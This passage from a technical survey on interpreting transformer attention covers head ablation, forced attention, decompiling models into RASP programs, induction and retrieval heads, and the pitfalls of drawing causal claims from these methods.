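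The link between using both layers and generalising depends on the architecture. Even single-stage models with two heads per layer generalised to longer lists, as did models with only one layer and two heads. Needing a second layer is therefore not a general sign that a model has learned a systematic sorting procedure.

### The same test on other tasks

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Removing the second layer again separated models that needed it from single-stage models that did not, but this time the single-stage models generalised better.

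Two-stage models did worse than single-stage models when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage models had more trouble with duplicates. This may be due to dilution, where many copies of the second-smallest number together outweigh the minimum. The researchers suggest that the extra layer helps with this, but they have not worked out the mechanism as fully as they have for sorting.

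They also tested a coin task, in which the model repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, it should write the remainders 6, 1 and 0. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to generalise better, but the relationship was weaker and the models formed a more continuous range.

All three tasks involve finding the next number in some order, but a rule learned from sorting would pick the wrong models for finding the minimum. For each new task, the researcher has to find out which inputs each solution fails on and whether those inputs become more common at the lengths being studied.

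### Comparing tasks by the heads they need

Removal can also show whether two tasks rely on the same heads. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers with six layers of six heads on groups of related tasks, using longer inputs for some tasks than others. Models trained only to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When they also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits, some could add at the longer lengths too, though success varied with the starting weights.

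To see whether the tasks shared a mechanism, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and recorded how far accuracy fell. This gave each task a six-by-six ablation map. They measured the average difference between two tasks' maps and, separately, the difference between the tasks' attention weights. They then checked whether both measures changed during training along with the accuracy gap between the tasks.

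| Tasks | Do differences between ablation maps follow the accuracy gap? | Do differences between attention weights follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Related string tasks | Yes | No |
| Related arithmetic tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated control tasks | No | No |

Comparing attention weights would have missed the relationship between the string tasks, possibly because related tasks can use the same heads to read different positions. For example, one related pair was switching the case of each letter in a string and doing the same while reversing the string, which require reading the string in opposite orders.

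The maps are weaker evidence than the forced-attention results. They show how much performance on a task depends on each head, but a model could use the same head differently in two tasks. Head sharing correlates with better generalisation across training checkpoints, but this doesn't establish that it caused the improvement. If a model already fails a task, removing a head can barely lower its score, so the map will be nearly blank whatever mechanism the model uses.

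### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

A researcher can also test an account of the whole computation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this by translating trained transformers into programs in a version of RASP whose attention operation is an ordinary softmax.

The method has two main steps. The first rewrites the transformer as a program that gives exactly the same outputs, provided a linear operation can replace each normalisation step. The program has separate variables for the different paths through the heads and layers, so it can be very long. A four-layer model trained to find the most frequent symbol became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

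The second step removes every part that has little effect on the output. It also replaces learned matrices with simple rules, such as "attend to the previous position", where the outputs still match. The four-layer model's program shrank to three lines, and so did a one-layer model's program that had started with 56. The remaining program averages over all the symbols to get the share of each, then chooses the symbol with the largest share.

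The recovered program for copying a string without repeated symbols has two attention steps. First, each position stores the symbol before it. Then the model finds the position whose stored symbol matches the one it has just written, and retrieves that position's own symbol. If the string is C A B and the model has just written C, it finds the position that stores C and retrieves A.

Huang and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to about 50 symbols. They counted a program as recovered if it matched all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 symbols. They recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model generalised to longer inputs, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages. They recovered none for the three algorithmic tasks and three languages on which the models failed to generalise.

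A program is a stronger test of a reading than a heatmap match. A heatmap shows only where a head attends on selected inputs. A program must also specify what the model does with the retrieved information and predict the output for any input up to the model's length limit. It must still work when everything it leaves out is removed.

Recovered programs can also keep readers from mistaking diffuse attention for a fault. In the sorting program, each number attends mainly to the smallest number above it. When no larger number remains, the attention becomes diffuse, which gives the last row a high entropy score. The next operation turns that diffuse result into the end marker, which stops the output.

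A program with a 90% match could still make systematic errors on rare inputs, and random test inputs contain few of those. The researchers also simplified and scored the programs on inputs from the same range of lengths, so the match doesn't show how well a program would predict the model's behaviour at lengths outside that range.

Failure to recover a program is harder to interpret. Recovery can fail even if the model follows a short algorithm, because the normalisation assumption may not hold or the feed-forward layers may be hard to divide into readable parts. For some models that didn't generalise, the researchers could recover a program when they required a match only at the training lengths. The sharp difference between models that generalised and models that didn't therefore depends partly on requiring a match on longer inputs, where the failing models may no longer follow one consistent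 procedure.

### Internal states that never occur naturally

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point 1.41 from the centre, so the two values never occur together naturally, even though each occurs separately.

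They also construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to examples of B makes the network classify them as A. But for one of the two B examples, the sum is positive only because of a unit that stays at zero on every natural input, so the changed classification does not show that the researcher has found how the network recognises A.

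Forcing attention carries the same risk. If a head normally spreads its weight over several positions, later layers may never have received one position's undiluted vector from it. Their response might then be poor evidence of how they normally behave. Copying weights from a real input avoids unnatural weights, but it can still combine the copied weights with content they never occur with.

An unnatural state can be harmless, because later layers may not use the part that changed. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the internal activity from its natural range, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For attention, it also helps to choose positions that the head attends to on some natural inputs, and to compare the resulting vectors with those the head normally produces.

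### Compensation by other parts of the model

An intervention can also have little effect because other parts of the model make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed from a language model, another can compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

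The compensation can be incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads in the language model Pythia-1B with their outputs on other inputs. It then compared the change in the correct next token's score with each head's direct contribution to that score. Without compensation, the score should fall by the full contribution. For many heads in later layers, it fell by less, but still noticeably.

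Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5 because the rest of the model makes up the other 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the effect of removal would greatly underestimate what the head normally contributes.

Measuring direct contributions and removing groups of heads together both help to reveal this. Removing groups matters more when a model has many heads. Gatmiry and colleagues found that in sorting models with up to three heads per layer, a layer in use needed all its heads. In models with four or eight heads per layer, they more often found second-layer heads they could remove without harm.

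### Effects that hold only on familiar inputs

An intervention can support a reading on inputs like those in training but not on the held-out inputs the reading is meant to explain. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences. The models learned to find the latest unmatched opening bracket. They were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, but only about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

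The researchers then reduced the queries and keys in the second layer to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified models made nearly all the same predictions as the originals, which suggested that four dimensions were enough. On new arrangements, the original models still generalised almost perfectly, but the simplified models' predictions differed considerably from theirs, so the discarded dimensions mattered mainly on the held-out inputs.

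They also forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This preserved the original behaviour on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where the altered models did slightly better. Some of the original errors there probably came from attention to other positions, but most remained after the change.

A researcher has to run the intervention separately on each kind of held-out input. If the altered model is meant to stand in for the original, the researcher should compare its answers with the original's as well as with the correct ones, because the altered model can be more accurate than the original without behaving like it.

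## Reading attention in large pretrained language models

A researcher who trains a small model to sort numbers knows its training data and can write down algorithms that would solve the task. A pretrained language model has learned to predict many kinds of text, and researchers have no agreed algorithm for most of what it does. It also has many more attention heads. Even GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models in this section, has 144. Many tasks share these heads, so removing one can harm a task for reasons unrelated to the researcher's interpretation of that head's attention.

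Outsiders also can't be sure that an input is held out, because they usually don't know exactly what the training data contained. They can use random tokens or invented names to build inputs whose content is almost certainly new, but the form of those inputs may be familiar. For example, a model may have seen repetition in training because web pages often repeat passages. Success on such an input shows that the model can apply a pattern to new content, but not that it can handle a new kind of problem.

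### Prompts with a known target

Without an agreed algorithm for the model as a whole, a researcher can still build a prompt in which the relevant position is known.

| Prompt | Example | Position that holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in a long text | "The code for the Marlow archive is 7419", hidden among thousands of words, then a question about the code | 7419 |
| A repeated sequence | "lamp river nine coat lamp river" | "nine", which followed "river" the first time |
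| A chain of assignments | "x = 4, y = 9, z = x, w = z, w =" | 4, at the start of the chain |

The chain needs the most care because the last position need not attend to the position that holds the answer. A model could work backwards from the question, with the last position attending to z, then x, then 4 in successive layers. It could also resolve each variable as it appears. The x in "z = x" would get the 4, the z in "w = z" would get it from that x, and the last position would attend only to that z. Under the second algorithm, the last row gives the 4 no weight, even though the answer depends on it. The target pattern for each algorithm must therefore specify the rows and the order of the layers.

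### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the best-known type of head, the induction head, by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must make the model more likely to predict that token next, so attending to the right token isn't enough to qualify.

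In small models, the induction mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The earlier head stores the previous token at each position, and the induction head uses this to find the token to copy. The program that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues recovered for copying strings follows the same two steps.

If a block of 50 random tokens appears twice, each token in the second copy should attend to the token 49 positions back. A head that always attends 49 positions back would also pass this test, so the block length has to vary between prompts.

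Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. They use this term to mean that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones, and they measure it as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced this difference. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

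Later ablations confirm that induction heads are important on the kind of input used to define them. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, though still above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

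The broader claim has weakened. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as translating a word. Few heads rank near the top on both measures, but heads of one type tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other. To separate their effects, the study removed the top heads of one type, except any that also ranked in the top 2% for the other. It concludes that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, drive learning from examples.

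Which type of head matters more also depends on the model and the position in the text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing induction heads did. For plain text prediction, the harm from removing induction heads grew with position over a context of 4,096 tokens. In the two modified models, but not the ordinary one, it eventually exceeded the harm from removing function-vector heads, which an ablation scored only on short prompts would not have shown.

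### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the hidden-fact prompt, usually called a needle in a haystack. They counted a head as copying a token if its largest weight fell on a token inside the needle and the model was writing that same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies:

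$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

This score is a form of largest-weight accuracy. The researchers averaged it over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it already knew. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between model families, so a list of retrieval heads from one family does not carry over to another.

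The ablations used new needles. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, while masking random heads did much less harm. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model often recalled part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park to eat it in. With more masked, it gave fluent but invented answers. When models invented answers, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, a common attention sink.

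The size of the effect varies between models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that masking these heads destroyed recall in OLMo but only reduced it from 1.00 to 0.58 in Qwen2.5. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

The original score for finding retrieval heads counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this score may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a passage. It instead ranks heads by how much attention goes from the question to the context in realistic long prompts, which is closer to target mass. *DySCO* (2026) adopts this method because it generalises well across tasks.

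A fixed list of heads may also be too simple. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) scores heads separately at each generated token. For consecutive tokens, the heads active at both made up 28% to 51% of the heads active at either. With 20 active heads at each token, about 9 to 13 would be shared. Averaging over prompts finds the heads active most often, which may not be the ones that produced a particular answer.

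### Where a head reads and what it writes

A more basic objection comes from Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. If a text mentions the Eiffel Tower in connection with Yuki and the answer is "Yuki", the useful head may read "Eiffel Tower" and write something that favours "Yuki". In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing towards the answer, and another gives it 0.08 and adds a good deal. They therefore score each position by

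$$\phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\; u_y \cdot f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the head's vector for position $j$, as before, and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the score of the correct token $y$. A head ranks highly if its contribution from the needle exceeds its contribution from an equally long stretch of the surrounding text.

The researchers tested the ranking on 800 new prompts whose answers the model couldn't simply copy. The table shows how much Qwen3-8B's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, after they ablated the top 50 heads.

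| How the heads were chosen | Overlap with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
| Literal copying | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Much of the improvement over literal copying came from comparing the needle with the rest of the text, which requires only attention weights. In three of six models, ablating the heads chosen by the contribution score did more damage than ablating those chosen by this attention-only score. The two scores did about equally well in two models, and the contribution score did worse in one when many heads were ablated. Attention is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate heads, though less reliable than the contribution score.

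Ablating the same 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.20 on a task similar to the chain of assignments, in which the model has to track an object through several moves. This shows that the heads contribute to tracking, but it doesn't show the order in which they read the moves.

Gema and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its query with an average query, so the head still attended to some tokens and produced an output. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, sets the head's output to zero and argues that this is the stricter test. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) does not use attention weights. It ranks heads by whether removing their output hurts retrieval and whether inserting that output into a prompt with a different question makes the retrieved answer more likely.

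### Redirecting attention to function tokens

Other studies average attention over all heads and layers, which makes a trace much harder to connect to behaviour. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tested whether such averages matter. Their main models were GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 (1B and 3B), and OPT-1.3B, and they used distilgpt2 in one experiment.

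Average attention fell steeply with distance. GPT-2 gave the token 80 positions back 92% less weight than the token 5 positions back, and OPT gave it 82% less. The researchers acknowledged that part of this decline occurs because the weights in a row must sum to 1. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) might relay information between distant tokens. Results from OPT gave this some support, since replacing prepositions usually did more harm than replacing the same number of content words. If the relay works through attention, giving function tokens more attention should help.

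To test this, they added a constant of up to 2.0 to the score of every function token, in every head and layer, before the softmax. The largest constant multiplies a function token's weight by about 7.4 relative to a non-function token's, but all function tokens get the same boost and the weights must still sum to 1. In relative terms, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller LLaMA (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

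| Model | Effect of redirecting attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Better at short distances (up to 2.8 percentage points), worse at longer ones (up to 1.5), about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 points, from only two runs |

The predicted improvement did not appear, and Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes processing without controlling it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that boosting a whole class of tokens everywhere doesn't help. A uniform boost may improve some heads and disrupt others. They also found no benefit at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, but did not check that attention had moved at those distances. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define for attention weights but not for this experiment's outcome,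 so it is unclear how directly the figures measure predictions.

They also argue that the decline in attention doesn't predict retrieval. Each prompt contained four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded 84% of the time, the smaller LLaMA 58.5% and GPT-2 10%, where guessing would give 25%. This order matches the attention results, since attention fell least in OPT and most in GPT-2, although the researchers say that the gap between OPT and LLaMA contradicts them. The results within OPT and within LLaMA support their view better, because both models retrieved more accurately at longer distances, where average attention was lower. But longer distances also changed the spacing between the facts, which could explain the improvement.

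### Attributing steps in a chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps seem to depend on looking back at earlier text. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads lowered a model's scores on reasoning tests when it wrote out its steps, but hardly changed them when it answered directly. The next question is which earlier steps a given step depends on, and whether attention can identify them.

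Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared several ways of estimating how much each reasoning step affects later ones. Their main method, AttriCoT, deletes each step in turn, runs the model on what remains, and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. They also tried an attention-based shortcut that takes less compute. In one transformer layer, they set the attention weights on a step's tokens to zero, rescaled the others, and passed the result almost directly to the output, skipping any later layers.

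To evaluate a method, they deleted up to 20% of all earlier steps, starting with those the method ranked highest, and recorded how far the probability of the later step fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for school maths problems; a larger area is better. DeepSeek trained the first three models to reason, starting from Llama and Qwen models.

| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
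|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors, best version | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model, best version | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention shortcut, best version | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

Thought Anchors masks each sentence and measures how this changes the model's predictions in later sentences. Using attention as a shortcut to rank the steps did far worse than either method that tests steps by masking or deleting them, and in three of the four models it did worse than asking a language model to rank them.

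The test favours AttriCoT, which ranks steps by deleting them and is then judged by what happens when they are deleted. The shortcut also ignores how a deleted step would have affected the steps after it. If step 3 uses step 1 and step 7 uses step 3, removing only the direct attention from step 7 to step 1 still lets step 1 influence step 7 through step 3. The low scores are therefore evidence against one-layer attention as a substitute for deletion, but they don't show how well intervening on attention in every layer would work.

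### Choosing, scoring and ablating heads

Suppose a researcher wants to know which heads a model uses to find an archive's code in a text, such as 7419 for the Marlow archive. Each text contains codes for six archives, so a head that attends to digits regardless of the archive won't pass. The researcher first deletes the sentence about Marlow and confirms that the model can no longer answer. They then restore the sentence and record attention while supplying the correct previous digits. If each digit is one token, the head should attend to the 4 in that sentence when the model is about to write the 4 in 7419.

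The researcher ranks all heads by target mass on 200 prompts of 2,000 tokens, leaving out the attention sink, and then fixes a list of the top ten to test on fresh prompts.

The second set uses new archives and codes. One third of the prompts are longer (8,000 tokens), one third use different wording ("To open the Marlow archive, enter 7419"), and one third change both. If target mass falls, the researcher can see whether length or wording is responsible. Uniform attention over 8,000 tokens would give the target 0.000125, so a mass of 0.05 is 400 times the uniform value. The researcher also reports the target's rank, in case dispersion has lowered its weight.

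On the second set, the researcher ablates all ten heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measures the log probability of the correct code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how easily this step can go wrong. In GPT-2 small, a final matrix mixes the outputs of a layer's heads. Huang audited existing code that zeroed part of the result after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output. The code's estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct estimates, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

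Huang also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. GPT-2 scored 99.5% on a copying task, where removing a head can lower the model's confidence without changing any answer, and 0% on arithmetic, where accuracy cannot fall. Log probability can change in both cases.

The ablation needs to be compared with ablations of random sets of ten heads, including sets from the same layers as the chosen ones. With 19 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so a stronger claim needs more sets. The ablation also needs to be tested on a task that doesn't require the hidden fact, such as naming a capital city. In Huang's study, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log probability of the right word on new copying prompts by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads from the same layers. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying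 than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.27). Four of the five were in the first two layers, so many tasks may depend on them.

| Target mass on the second set | Harm from ablation, compared with the controls | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | Larger, mainly on the archive task | The heads attend to the right digit, and the model relies on them as a group for prompts like these |
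| High | Larger, but equally so on other tasks | The model needs the heads, perhaps for something more general than retrieval |
| High | No larger | The heads attend to the right digit, but the model can answer without them |
| Low | Larger | The model needs the heads, but probably not for reading the digit directly |
| Low | No larger | The choice of heads did not carry over to the new prompts |

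Even the first result doesn't show that the heads contribute by reading the digit. The researcher can test that by forcing the heads' attention onto another archive's code and checking whether the model writes that code instead.

If ablating the heads has no effect, the researcher can ablate larger groups, since other heads may do the same job. If that has no effect either, the model probably gets the code from somewhere else, such as a later position that has already gathered the sentence's content. A negative result can't mean that the model ignores the sentence, because deleting the sentence made the model fail.
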